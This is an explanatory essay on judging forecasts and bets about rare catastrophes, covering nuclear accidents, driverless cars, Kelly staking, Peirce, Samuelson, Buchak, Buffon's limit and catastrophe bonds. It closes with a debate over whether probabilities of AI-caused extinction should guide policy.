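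An examiner can avoid this problem by grouping cases by forecast rather than by outcome, for example by collecting all the days on which someone gave at least a 20% chance of a flood and counting the floods. Lerch and colleagues also consider weighted scores, which emphasise extreme outcomes but still penalise false alarms. These scores restore the correct ranking of the three forecasters. But they were generally no better than ordinary scores at identifying the better of two forecasts. A theorem by Neyman and Egon Pearson helps explain why. When one of the two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test compares the probabilities they gave to the whole record, which is the same as comparing their total logarithmic scores.

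### Forecasting how large a loss will be

The owner's bet has a fixed penalty of $1,000,000. An insurer who promises to pay for whatever damage an accident causes also needs to forecast how large the damage will be, including the small probability of an enormous loss. Statisticians call these rare, enormous losses the tail of the loss distribution.

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that average scores are a poor guide to tails. Let G be the true distribution of losses and F a distribution with a heavier tail, meaning that very large losses are far more common under F. A mixture that gives F a small weight λ and G the weight 1 − λ has the wrong tail, however small λ is. Yet under any proper score, the average penalty for forecasting the mixture instead of the truth is at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed number, so it shrinks to zero as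 λ does.

Suppose accident losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $1 million. The probability of a loss above $20 million is then about 2 in a billion. A forecaster instead uses a mixture that gives 99.9% weight to this distribution and 0.1% to a heavy-tailed one, in which the probability of a loss above x million dollars is 1/(1 + x)². The mixture makes a loss above $20 million about 1,100 times as likely as it really is, and a loss above $30 million about 11 million times as likely. Yet using it lowers the forecaster's average logarithmic score by only about 0.000005 per accident. An insurer makes the dangerous mistake if it forecasts the exponential distribution when the mixture is true. That mistake lowers the average score by roughly ten times as much, but still by less than 0.0001.

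Despite the theorem, proper scores can still assess some forecasts of large losses. Whether a loss will exceed $20 million is a yes-or-no event, so a proper score can grade forecasts of it, given enough cases. Brehmer and Strokorb note that people often need a high percentile of the losses rather than the behaviour of the tail at infinity, and scores can assess forecasts of a percentile. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns, however, that similar scores don't imply similar tails, and that even a suitable score may need a large sample when the events are rare.

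Another approach is to check the tail directly. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) proposes two comparisons above a high threshold. The number of outcomes that exceed the threshold should match the number implied by the forecasts, and the sizes of those outcomes should match the forecast distribution of sizes above the threshold. A forecaster can pass either comparison and fail the other. For example, someone who always halves the probability of a flood, but correctly describes how deep floods get when they happen, passes the comparison of sizes but predicts too few floods.

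They applied these checks to 81,548 one-day forecasts of rain and snow at 112 stations in central Europe. Two statistical methods for correcting the raw forecasts had average scores within about 1% of each other, but the one with the slightly better score badly underestimated heavy rain. An examiner using only the usual checks would have approved that method. The other method, based on a distribution designed for extremes, was much more reliable, though it narrowly failed a test of how often rainfall exceeded 15 millimetres.

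In 2024 Allen and colleagues wrote that no methods existed for correcting a badly calibrated tail. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) then described how to penalise tail errors during training, and *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) deals with correcting predictions afterwards. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) uses tail calibration to assess AI forecasts of record-breaking heat. Weather forecasters can do this because they get new observations from many places every day. About 400 of the 81,548 observations were above the 15-millimetre threshold, whereas nobody has records of 400 serious accidents at plants like the owner's.

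### Nuclear reactors

The nuclear industry has a longer record than most, and engineers' estimates to compare it with. In a core melt, a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, whether or not radioactive material escapes. Engineers estimate the probability of a core melt by tracing the sequences of pump failures, valve failures and human errors that could lead to one, and combining the failure rates.

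*How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) compares estimated rates of core melts with the recorded rate. The first large American study, in 1975, estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper bound of about one in 3,300. By 2008 the industry's estimate was one in 50,000. The worldwide record up to 2011 had 10 core melts in about 14,500 reactor-years, or one in 1,450, counting the three reactors that melted at Fukushima in March 2011 as one accident.

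Two months after Fukushima, an engineer and an economist used this sort of record to claim in a French newspaper that a major accident in Europe within 30 years was a certainty. They took the rate of four reactor explosions in 14,000 reactor-years and multiplied it by Europe's 143 reactors and by 30 years. The result, 1.22, is an expected number of accidents, but they read it as a probability above 100%. If accidents are independent, the probability of at least one is about 70%.

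Escobar Rangel and Lévêque then re-estimated the rate of core melts in several ways, with and without Fukushima. They took two Bayesian priors from the engineers' studies, one equivalent to an imaginary record of one core melt in 3,500 reactor-years and the other to one in 10,000. They also fitted a model in which the rate falls steadily over time. The third column below shows their results as the average time between core melts for a world fleet of 433 reactors.

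| Method | Core melts per 10,000 reactor-years | One in the world every | Increase due to Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 6.7 | 3.5 years | 8% |
| Bayesian, prior of 1 in 3,500 | 6.0 | 3.9 years | 7% |
| Bayesian, prior of 1 in 10,000 | 4.3 | 5.4 years | 8% |
| Steadily falling rate | 0.32 | 72 years | 230% |

The frequentist and Bayesian figures are close together. The estimate depends much more on whether accidents from the 1960s are relevant to reactors today. If the accident rate is constant, Fukushima was one more accident in a long series and hardly changes the estimate. If the rate has been falling by about 11% a year, as the fourth model implies, Fukushima was a surprise and raises the estimate much more. In a further model, which gives recent years more weight and lets each year's risk depend on earlier ones, the estimate rises by a factor of ten.

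The long gap between core melts before Fukushima suggests that the rate was falling. The previous core melt at a power reactor was at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989. From 1990 to 2010 the world's reactors ran for roughly 9,000 reactor-years without another. At the frequency observed up to 2010, we would expect between five and six melts in that time, and the probability of none would be about 0.4%. This somewhat overstates the evidence against a constant rate, because the count starts just after an accident, but a constant rate still looks doubtful.

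But dropping the old accidents leaves too little data to test the engineers' estimate. From 1990 to 2011 there was one accident in about 9,500 reactor-years. At the industry's figure of one in 50,000 reactor-years, the probability of at least one accident was 17%, so the record gives no reason to reject that figure. The upper confidence bound from the same record is about one in 2,000, which is 25 times as high. This counts Fukushima as one accident, since one tsunami disabled all three reactors and their core melts were hardly independent. Counting them separately would make the industry's figure look far less plausible, because at that figure the probability of three or more core melts was only 0.1%.

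Critics of the engineers' method have evidence beyond Fukushima. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, a summary by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, cites the researchers Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette, who say statistical studies have "almost universally" found that assessments made this way greatly underestimate the risk. It also cites the physicist M. V. Ramana's criticism of the French manufacturer Areva's claim that its EPR reactor would suffer core damage once in 1.6 million years. Confirming that figure from experience would take about 4.8 million reactor-years without core damage, or 11,000 years if all 433 of the world's reactors were EPRs.

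Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents*, criticize both engineers' risk assessments and observed accident frequencies as evidence. The assessments assume that everyone follows the safety rules and that nothing unforeseen can happen, and they are meant to find weak points in a plant, not to produce one overall number. The accident frequencies combine different reactors, countries and regulators, and each accident changes the safety standards for other reactors. For an accident with a large release of radioactive material, the rate is one per 10 million reactor-years in the assessments and one per 10,000 in the accident record, a thousandfold difference.

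They keep both figures and let the decision-maker choose how much weight to give the worse one. If it gets all the weight and a large release does €180 billion of damage, the expected cost of accidents is about €1.70 per megawatt-hour of electricity, which they consider small compared with the cost of building a new plant. A factor of a thousand may therefore not matter to someone deciding on expected cost alone.

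### Driverless cars

Experience with cars accumulates much faster than with reactors, but fatal crashes are rare per mile. RAND, an American research organisation, calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. The figure follows from the 3/n rule and a human rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

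A Bayesian can object that this calculation ignores everything engineers know about the car before it goes on the road. But a full prior must assign a weight to every possible death rate, and nobody has good grounds for choosing those weights. Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise from research on the reliability of safety-critical software. It requires only a partial prior, such as a 50% credence that the car is at least ten times as safe as a human driver. It then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement leads to the least favourable conclusion.

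Let θ be the credence that the death rate is at most ε, the engineers' target, and let b be the human rate. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, the highest rate that still meets the target, and everything else just above b, where a safe record counts against it as little as possible. After n miles without a death, the credence that the car is no deadlier than a human driver is then at least

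θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−bn))

With a target of one tenth of the human rate, reaching 95% takes the following distances:

| Initial credence that the car meets the target | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Someone who starts at 50% confidence needs more miles than RAND's calculation requires, so using prior knowledge doesn't always shorten the test. Someone who starts at 90% needs far fewer, but then most of the final confidence comes from the engineers' work rather than the test. At 95% the car would need no miles, and an examiner would want to know how the engineers arrived at that figure.

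Less serious crashes can provide data sooner. If injuries are a hundred times as common as deaths, an examiner can show that a fleet causes no more injuries than human drivers in about a hundredth of the distance needed to show the same for deaths. But to draw any conclusion about deaths from injuries, the examiner has to assume that driverless cars have the same ratio of deaths to injuries as human drivers. That assumption would be false for a car that avoids most minor collisions but occasionally fails to brake at high speed. After a software update, miles driven with the old version may also provide little evidence about the new one.

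The same conservative method works for the owner's bet, with 1% as the target and the break-even probability of 4.76% as the limit. A bettor who was 50% sure that the plant met the target when it opened can be at least 72% sure, after 24 safe years, that its accident rate is no higher than the break-even probability. That bettor would need about 76 safe years to be 95% sure, more than the 62 years the rule requires. A bettor who started out 90% sure can be at least 96% sure after the same 24 years.

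## Whether a favourable average justifies a single ruinous bet

A bettor with a credence of 3.8% in an accident has an expected gain of $9,600 from one year of the owner's bet. If the bettor has exactly $1,000,000 in savings, they also have a credence of 3.8% in losing all of it. It isn't obvious why the $9,600 average should matter to someone who may get to bet only once.

### Peirce's two packs of cards

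Charles Peirce raised this problem in an 1878 essay, reprinted in *Chance, Love, and Logic* (1923). In his example, a man must draw one card from one of two packs. The first holds 25 red cards and one black, and the second holds 25 black cards and one red. A red card will bring him eternal happiness and a black card eternal misery, and he will never draw again. Peirce thought it folly to deny that the man should choose the first pack.

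But Peirce also defined probability as the share of true conclusions in a kind of inference that people repeat indefinitely, so on his view a single draw has no probability. If the man chooses the first pack and draws the black card, he may console himself that he acted reasonably, but Peirce replied that this would only show his reason was worthless. Adding up all the risks of a lifetime doesn't solve the problem, because the results of a finite number of risks may not match the probabilities.

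Peirce concluded that people can reason logically about chances only if they care about more than their own fate and extend their interests to a community without limits in space or time. Someone who cares equally about everyone who will ever face such a choice has a long series to consider, and in that series the first pack is clearly better. Peirce wrote that "logic is rooted in the social principle." His example was a soldier who runs to scale a wall, knowing that he will probably be shot, because he also cares whether his regiment takes the fort. Peirce did not require ordinary people to be this heroic, as long as they choose what such a person would choose.

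This works for the cards because the selfish and unselfish choices are the same, but in the owner's bet they can differ. A community that takes the bet at thousands of plants with a 3% accident rate will almost certainly gain, so someone who identified completely with the community would accept. But a bettor whose plant has an accident will still be penniless unless the other members share the loss.

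Peirce returned to single cases in *Lowell Lecture VI* (1903). He said that if a lady is afraid to board a steamer, it is a good argument to tell her that only one passage in thousands brings serious harm to a passenger. But he thought it "a serious error of logic" to tell her that the theory of probability shows what is wise in an individual case, since the theory applies only to the long run. That leaves open why the statistic is a good argument for taking a single trip.

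### Repetition or consistency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* discusses two types of argument for maximising expected utility, one based on the long run and the other on representation theorems, such as Savage's.

The long-run argument is that someone who always chooses the option with the highest expected value will end up with more than someone who doesn't. Höltgen's theorem is a version of this argument for a finite number of decisions. It assumes that the predictions are calibrated and that the person wants the highest total utility. Höltgen points out that someone who cared only about their worst single result would carry an umbrella whenever there was any chance of rain. Similarly, a bettor who mainly wants to avoid ruin may not choose the option with the highest expected value.

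Savage's argument rests on the consistency of a person's preferences, so it applies even to a choice made only once. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, stress that nobody has to receive the expected utility, and that it may not be the value of any possible outcome. Peirce's man can choose the first pack simply because he prefers happiness to misery and thinks the first pack more likely to bring it.

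But this argument supports maximising expected utility, not expected money, and it puts no limit on how bad losing everything may be. In the earlier example, the loss is 49 times as bad for one bettor as the win is good. She should refuse the owner's bet if her credence in the loss is above 2%, and consistency gives her no reason to accept just because the average in dollars is favourable.

### Samuelson's colleague

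People often assume that repetition would make a risky bet acceptable, which the economist Paul Samuelson called a fallacy of large numbers. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, he illustrated it with a bet he had offered some colleagues at lunch on a coin toss, with $200 to win and $100 to lose. One of them refused because he would feel the loss of $100 more than the gain of $200, but said he would accept 100 such bets.

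The colleague was right that he would almost certainly come out ahead. He would lose money overall only if he guessed 33 or fewer of the 100 tosses correctly, a chance of about 1 in 2,300. But the worst possible loss would rise from $100 to $10,000. Samuelson proved that if someone who maximises expected utility would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth they might reach along the way, they must also refuse any number of tosses. Suppose the colleague has played 99 tosses. Whatever has happened so far, he would rather not play the last one, so he should prefer 99 tosses to 100. By the same reasoning, he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

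In the owner's bet, with a 3% accident rate, a bettor who agreed to repeat the bet every year for 100 years would have an 18% chance of losing money overall. Over 1,000 years, that chance would fall to about 0.1%, but the worst possible loss would be $1 billion.

Samuelson's theorem doesn't cover someone who refuses a single bet now but would accept it if they were richer. He warned in a footnote that a long sequence of such bets may be worthwhile for that person.

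He also considered whether his colleague might be following another rule, that of choosing whichever option is more likely to leave one better off. That rule would favour the owner's bet even if the accident probability were 40% and the penalty a billion dollars. It can also produce circular preferences. Suppose X is slightly more likely to bring a small gain than a large loss, Y changes nothing, and Z is slightly more likely to bring a small loss than a large gain. The rule favours X over Y and Y over Z, but it also favours Z over X, because Z gives a better result than X about three times in four.

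### Average wealth and ruin

Suppose many bettors stake all their money each year on the owner's terms, each at a separate plant with an accident rate of 1% a year. Their money grows by 5% after a safe year and is gone after an accident. Their average wealth is multiplied by 0.99 × 1.05 = 1.0395 each year, so after 100 years it is about 48 times as large. But only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the bettors still have any money, and each of them has about 131 times what they started with. After 1,000 years the average is far larger, but only about one bettor in 23,000 has any money left.

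Peirce thought that every gambler who plays long enough must eventually be ruined. He described the martingale, in which a gambler doubles the bet after each loss, so that the first win leaves them $1 ahead. Someone who starts with $1,023 and bets $1 first has enough money for ten bets, and loses all of it if they lose all ten. With a fair coin, each attempt has 1,023 chances in 1,024 of gaining $1 and one chance of losing everything. This is like an extreme version of the owner's bet. Peirce thought that insurance companies faced the same fate, however careful their directors were.

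Ullian (1962), in *Peirce, Gambling, and Insurance*, showed that on its most plausible reading this claim is mathematically false. The owner's bet can illustrate why. Suppose a bettor with an initial fortune of u thousand dollars takes the standard bet every year, without raising the stake, at a plant with a 3% accident rate. There is a positive number R for which

0.97 × e^(−50R) + 0.03 × e^(1,000R) = 1

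and it is about 0.00086. If w is the bettor's current wealth in thousands of dollars, the expected value of e^(−Rw) stays the same from year to year. It starts at e^(−Ru) and would be at least 1 if the bettor ran out of money. So, by the reasoning behind Ville's inequality, the probability of ever running out is at most e^(−Ru). That is about 1.4% for a bettor who starts with $5 million, and 42% for one who starts with $1 million.

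The probability of eventual ruin can stay below 1 because the stake stays fixed while the bettor's reserves tend to grow. Peirce's conclusion that ruin is certain is correct for someone who keeps staking their whole fortune, or who plays a fair or unfavourable game against a much richer opponent.

### The Kelly stake

In 1956, J. L. Kelly published a rule for choosing the stake that maximises the long-run growth rate of a gambler's wealth. If a coin toss pays even money and the gambler wins with probability p, the rule is to stake a fraction 2p − 1 of their wealth. Elm Wealth (2016), an investment firm, explains that someone who bets much more than this may never recover from a bad run, while betting much less wastes good opportunities.

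The same method gives a stake for the owner's bet if the bettor can take it at any size. Let f be the share of the bettor's wealth that an accident would cost. A safe year then adds f/20, because the prize is one twentieth of the penalty. If the probability of an accident is p, the average growth in the logarithm of wealth is

g(f) = (1 − p) × ln(1 + f/20) + p × ln(1 − f)

The logarithm turns the yearly multiplications into additions, so that a long series of years averages out to g. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − p)/(20 + f) = p/(1 − f), and therefore

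f = 1 − 21p

The stake falls to zero when p reaches 1/21, the break-even probability.

| Credence in an accident | Stake, as a share of wealth | Wealth needed to stake $1,000,000 | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 83% | $1.2 million | 2.6% |
| 1% | 79% | $1.3 million | 2.3% |
| 3% | 37% | $2.7 million | 0.4% |
| 3.8% | 19% | $5.2 million | 0.1% |
| 6.8% | None | – | – |

If the chance of an accident is 3.8%, even the best stake increases the bettor's wealth by only about 0.1% a year, and an accident would cost 19% of that wealth. The expected value of $9,600 makes the bet look much more attractive than this growth rate does.

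If the true accident rate is 1%, different stakes lead to the following results after 100 years, as multiples of the starting wealth:

| Share staked every year | Average wealth | Median wealth | Bettors with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 48 | 0 | 63% |
| 79% | 22 | 9.7 | 0% |
| 19% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0% |

Even at the Kelly stake of 79%, about 8% of bettors have three or more accidents and end up with less than half of what they started with. The stake also depends on the bettor's credence. Someone who stakes 79% because they believe the risk is 1%, when it is really 3.8%, will lose about 2.3% of their wealth a year in the long run.

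The Kelly rule maximises expected utility, with the logarithm of wealth as the utility. Losing everything then has a utility of minus infinity, so someone who follows the rule would refuse to stake their last dollar at any odds. But they might still risk nearly everything. If the risk of an accident were 1%, a bettor with $1,010,000 who followed the rule would take the full $1,000,000 bet rather than refuse it, although an accident would leave them with $10,000. People who would hate to be left with $10,000 have a reason to stake less than the Kelly amount.

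### Averages over time

The physicist Ole Peters thinks the difference between average wealth and what happens to one gambler exposes a basic error in economics. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) describes a bet on a fair coin that increases a gambler's wealth by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails. The expected gain from each toss is 5%. But a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in the long run a gambler's wealth shrinks by about 5% a toss. After 100 tosses, average wealth is 131 times the starting amount, but a gambler with exactly 50 heads has about 0.5% of the starting amount left, and only 14% of gamblers are ahead.

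In their terminology, a quantity is ergodic if its expected value equals its average over time. Wealth in the coin game isn't ergodic, so they argue that its expected value is irrelevant to a single gambler, who can't share the winnings of luckier gamblers. They recommend maximising the growth rate of wealth over time instead, which implies a utility function that depends on how wealth changes. The function is the logarithm of wealth if gains and losses are proportional to wealth, as for an investor, and wealth itself if they are fixed amounts, as they might be for an employee without savings. Risk aversion would then depend mainly on people's circumstances rather than their personalities.

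Doctor and colleagues reply that expected utility was never meant as an average over time or over people. They also construct a case where maximising the average growth rate leads to the wrong choice. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A always divides their wealth by 1,000 each round, which leaves less than a cent at the end. Process B has a 99.99% chance each round of multiplying their wealth by ten, and otherwise wipes out practically everything. B therefore has a more than 99.9% chance of leaving them with $10 million, but its rare loss is so extreme that A has the higher average growth rate.

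Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two approaches in a problem about how much to invest in shares. On standard assumptions, a person who maximises expected utility should invest the share

(μ − r) / (γσ²)

where μ − r is the extra return expected from the shares, σ is their volatility and γ is the person's risk aversion. Growth maximisation gives the same answer only if γ is 1, which is the logarithmic case. If the extra return is 5% and the volatility 20%, maximising growth means investing 125% of one's wealth, with borrowed money. A person whose γ is 3 would invest 42%, and expected utility theory counts both as reasonable. Toda admits that this comparison won't persuade anyone who rejects expected utility.

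His main complaint is that Peters's approach makes few testable predictions. The September 2026 revision of Peters and Adamou's paper does include one, that people's apparent risk aversion should change when the way their wealth grows changes. The paper cites recent experiments as strong evidence for this. Doctor and colleagues had criticised an earlier experiment of this kind, in which people made 312 choices but only ten, picked at random, affected their payment.

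The growth rate is a better guide than expected wealth for a bettor who stakes a large share of their savings every year. It can also show that the problem with a bet is its size. Someone who stakes only a quarter of their money on Peters's coin each time gains about 0.6% a toss in the long run. But the growth rate also matters only over a long series of bets, so it doesn't solve Peirce's problem.

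### Giving more weight to the worse outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a person may rationally avoid risk even when they know the probabilities and have already taken into account how much they care about each outcome. A review of her book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains her objection to expected utility. On the standard theory, a 50% chance of winning a million dollars adds the same amount to a gamble's value whatever the other outcomes are. Buchak thinks the amount it adds can depend on the gamble as a whole.

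Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it. Instead of multiplying an improvement by its probability q, she multiplies it by r(q), where r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. For outcomes x₁ to xₙ, in order from worst to best, the value of a gamble is

u(x₁) + Σ r(probability of at least xᵢ) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)), summed from i = 2 to n

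If r(q) = q, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(q) = q², which reduces an 80% chance to a weight of 64% and a 30% chance to 9%. In one of Buchak's examples, a risky job at a start-up has an expected utility of 4.01 and a dull but stable job has 4. With r(q) = q², the start-up's value falls to 3.10 and the stable job's remains 4.

In the owner's bet, the worst outcome is losing $1,000,000, and with probability 1 − p the bettor does better than that by $1,050,000. If utility is measured in dollars, the cautious bettor values the bet at

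(1 − p)² × $1,050,000 − $1,000,000

This comes to $29,000 when p is 1% and −$12,000 when p is 3%. The bettor breaks even at 2.4%, about half the usual break-even probability.

With r(q) = q², the value of any gamble equals the average of the worse result from two independent tries. At a 3% accident rate, the cautious bettor refuses one plant but values a package of 100 separate plants at more than $800,000, because even the worse of two tries at the whole package usually makes money. Buchak's theory can therefore justify the answer that Samuelson called a fallacy. But if the bettor could take the plants one at a time and stop at any point, they would refuse the last one, and Samuelson's step-by-step argument would apply again. Critics argue that people who follow Buchak's theory will sometimes pass up a certain gain or accept a certain loss. She replies that none of these arguments shows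 that maximizing expected utility is the only rational way to choose.

People may also give rare losses extra weight because they doubt the stated probabilities. *What are we weighting for?* (Peters, Adamou and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an event that happens in 0.1% of cases. Nearly all records of 100 cases will contain it once or not at all, so the observed frequency will be either zero or ten times too high. Someone who must rely on such a record has good reason to treat a rare event as more likely than it looks, even if an experimenter who knows the true probability would call this a bias.

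### Ignoring very small probabilities

Clark, in *Allais paradox*, describes a more drastic form of caution. The economist Maurice Allais thought that prudent people first set a maximum loss that they don't want to exceed in any case. A bettor with $1,000,000 in savings who did this would refuse the owner's bet however unlikely an accident was. But applied strictly, the rule would also keep people at home. Francis, in *Summary*, points out that a car might kill someone who walks to the shops, yet it would be unreasonably timid to go without toilet paper to avoid that risk.

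So anyone with a maximum loss also needs to ignore some probabilities. The naturalist Buffon proposed a limit in his 1777 essay, which Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca translated in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Buffon, Georges Louis Leclerc*, his lowest degree of certainty was "moral certainty", which set the limit below which probabilities were negligible in practice. He put this limit at one in 10,000 because people disregard the possibility of dying within the next 24 hours.

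The historian Edward Gibbon was not convinced. In his *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*, he accepted that people disregard this risk but put it down to thoughtlessness. He asked whether ticket holders would be perfectly at ease if a public lottery with 10,000 tickets were about to choose one of them for immediate death.

Buffon applied his limit to the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The game pays $1 if heads comes on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds 50 cents to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. If players ignore probabilities below one in 10,000, only the first 13 tosses count and the game is worth $6.50.

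The philosopher Bradley Monton defends a similar rule in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. He argues that people who maximise expected utility will, in some situations, almost certainly end up poor and close to death for no good reason. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, observes that so many theories recommend ignoring some possibilities because doing so appears to solve many problems in decision theory.

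The main difficulty with Buffon's limit is that small risks add up. An annual accident risk of 3% is about one in 12,000 a day. Someone who applied the limit to the owner's bet one day at a time would treat the plant as safe every day and accept a penalty of any size in exchange for a dollar a day, but would take the 3% risk into account if they considered the whole year at once. The result also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. In a lottery with 20,000 tickets, each ticket's chance of winning is below the limit, but one of them will win.

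Pruss (2022) regards the way small risks add up over a long run as the biggest objection to ignoring them. He suggests instead treating any outcome beyond an upper or lower utility limit as if its utility were exactly at that limit, so an improbable disaster still counts, but as a less extreme one.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that any theory about such choices has at least one unwelcome consequence. In their example, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 99.9%. After 50,000 exchanges, the man has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living any longer, and he dies that night.

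Suppose each exchange is an improvement, and that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The last ticket must then be better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory with this result "reckless". On a "timid" theory, at least one exchange is not an improvement, because no prize, however large, would make up for the tiny loss of probability. The remaining option is to reject the second assumption.

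A theory that ignores small probabilities is timid. A man who used Buffon's limit would accept the first 9,205 exchanges, because the ticket's probability of working would still be just above one in 10,000, and refuse the next one. By then he would have given up a guaranteed year of life for a ticket that almost never works. A much higher limit would stop him sooner, but it would also make him ignore risks that most people take seriously.

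For harms, the timid mistake is to refuse a deal that would make a possible disaster far milder but very slightly more likely. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments count especially heavily against timidity about harms. One defence of timidity is that beyond some point a bad outcome can hardly get any worse. That is plausible for a bettor's own money, since nobody can lose more than everything they have, but much less plausible for years of suffering, because each extra year seems just as bad as the last.

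### Sharing the risk

An insurer can often accept a bet that would be reckless for one person, because it divides the loss among many people. According to Samuelson, insurers reduce risk by subdividing it, not merely by adding new risks. If an insurance company covers twice as many ships but keeps the same owners, its largest possible loss doubles. If it also doubles its number of owners, the largest loss per owner stays the same and becomes less likely. By the same reasoning, Samuelson's colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2, instead of 100 bets at the original size.

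Suppose 100 bettors each take a hundredth of the owner's bet at each of 100 plants with independent accident rates of 3%. Each bettor still has an expected gain of $18,500. Alone, each would have had a 3% chance of losing $1,000,000. In the pool, each has an 18% chance of losing money, but only about a 1% chance of losing $34,000 or more.

Pooling works much less well when accidents tend to happen together. If one flood would hit all 100 plants, each member of the pool still has a 3% chance of losing $1,000,000. Intermediate cases depend on the correlation between the plants' results, ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always have accidents together. With n plants, the standard deviation of a member's result is

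σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where σ is the standard deviation for a single plant, here about $179,000. For 100 independent plants this gives $18,000, and with a correlation of 0.1 it gives $59,000. Adding more plants hardly helps, because with this correlation the figure can never fall below $57,000, which is what ten independent plants would give. This is why an insurer can cope with thousands of separate house fires more easily than with one hurricane.

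Insurers can pass such losses on to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance and receive interest plus a premium. If a specified kind of disaster happens, the insurer uses some or all of their money to pay claims, and they don't get that money back. The premium is usually well above the expected loss, often around double or more. Investors have reason to ask for this because one storm can cause losses on several bonds at once and the probabilities come from models that may be wrong.

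The owner's bet resembles a one-year catastrophe bond for $1,000,000 with a premium of 5%. If the probability of an accident is 1%, as the plant's engineer believes, the premium is five times the expected loss. If the probability is 3.8%, the premium is only 1.3 times the expected loss. An investor who wanted a premium of at least twice the expected loss would take the bet only if their credence in an accident was 2.5% or less. A pension fund with $1 billion might accept a smaller margin, because an accident would cost it only 0.1% of its money.

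## Probabilities for catastrophes without precedent

An investor in a catastrophe bond can study past storms before deciding what premium to ask, but there is no record of human extinctions to study. People still assign probabilities to human extinction, and in recent years they have argued most about the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it. Some think such numbers are the clearest way to state an opinion, and others think they should not be used in public decisions.

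### The case for stating a number

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* first argues that these probabilities are more precise than ordinary language. Suppose experts conclude that people are very unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. The same phrase applies to reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, though Pluto would take extraordinary luck and Andromeda would take new physics. The experts could invent more phrases for degrees of unlikelihood, or they could just say that the chance of reaching Mars is 5%. A space agency might well act differently at 5% and at 25%, and "unlikely" covers both.

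Alexander points to Samotsvety, a team that has won forecasting contests. If they give a 17% probability that a president will be impeached, an oil trader who relies on their figures will do better in the long run than one who picks numbers at random. He sees no reason not to call such a number the chance of impeachment. Anyone with a metaphysical objection can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way. He puts the probability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 at 20%.

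The step from impeachment to extinction is the weak part of this argument. Alexander says that other good forecasters would independently reach a number close to Samotsvety's for an impeachment, but the team's own members disagree about AI. Samotsvety (2024) published six members' probabilities of an AI calamity within ten years: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. One member reached 40% by giving superintelligent AI a 40% chance of arriving in that time, and AI a 70% chance of killing a million people if it did arrive and a 20% chance if it didn't. Another said they wavered between 0.2% and 20%. The team's combined figure was 9.7%, which matches the geometric mean of the six odds. The ordinary average of the six probabilities is 17%.

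Alexander says a probability is the result of reasoning, in answer to critics who complain that people use probabilities as a substitute for it. He compares citing the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 20% probability of catastrophe to citing climatologists' belief in global warming. Neither is an argument, but both point to experts' arguments, which anyone can read. Alexander grants that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars, but he still thinks a number is the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

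### The duty to justify a policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that people can, in principle, give probabilities to unique events. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they object to how governments might use these probabilities. A person who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to justify them to anyone. But a government that restricts the release of AI models limits people's freedom, and some people lose more than others. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the government must be able to justify the restriction to the people it affects, along with any probability the policy depends on.

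Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from past cases. Such an estimate needs a reference class, and forecasters have tried extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. In their view, none of these helps predict whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that no event has one correct reference class, so the difference between estimating AI risk and estimating risk for car insurance is a matter of degree, but they think the difference is very large.

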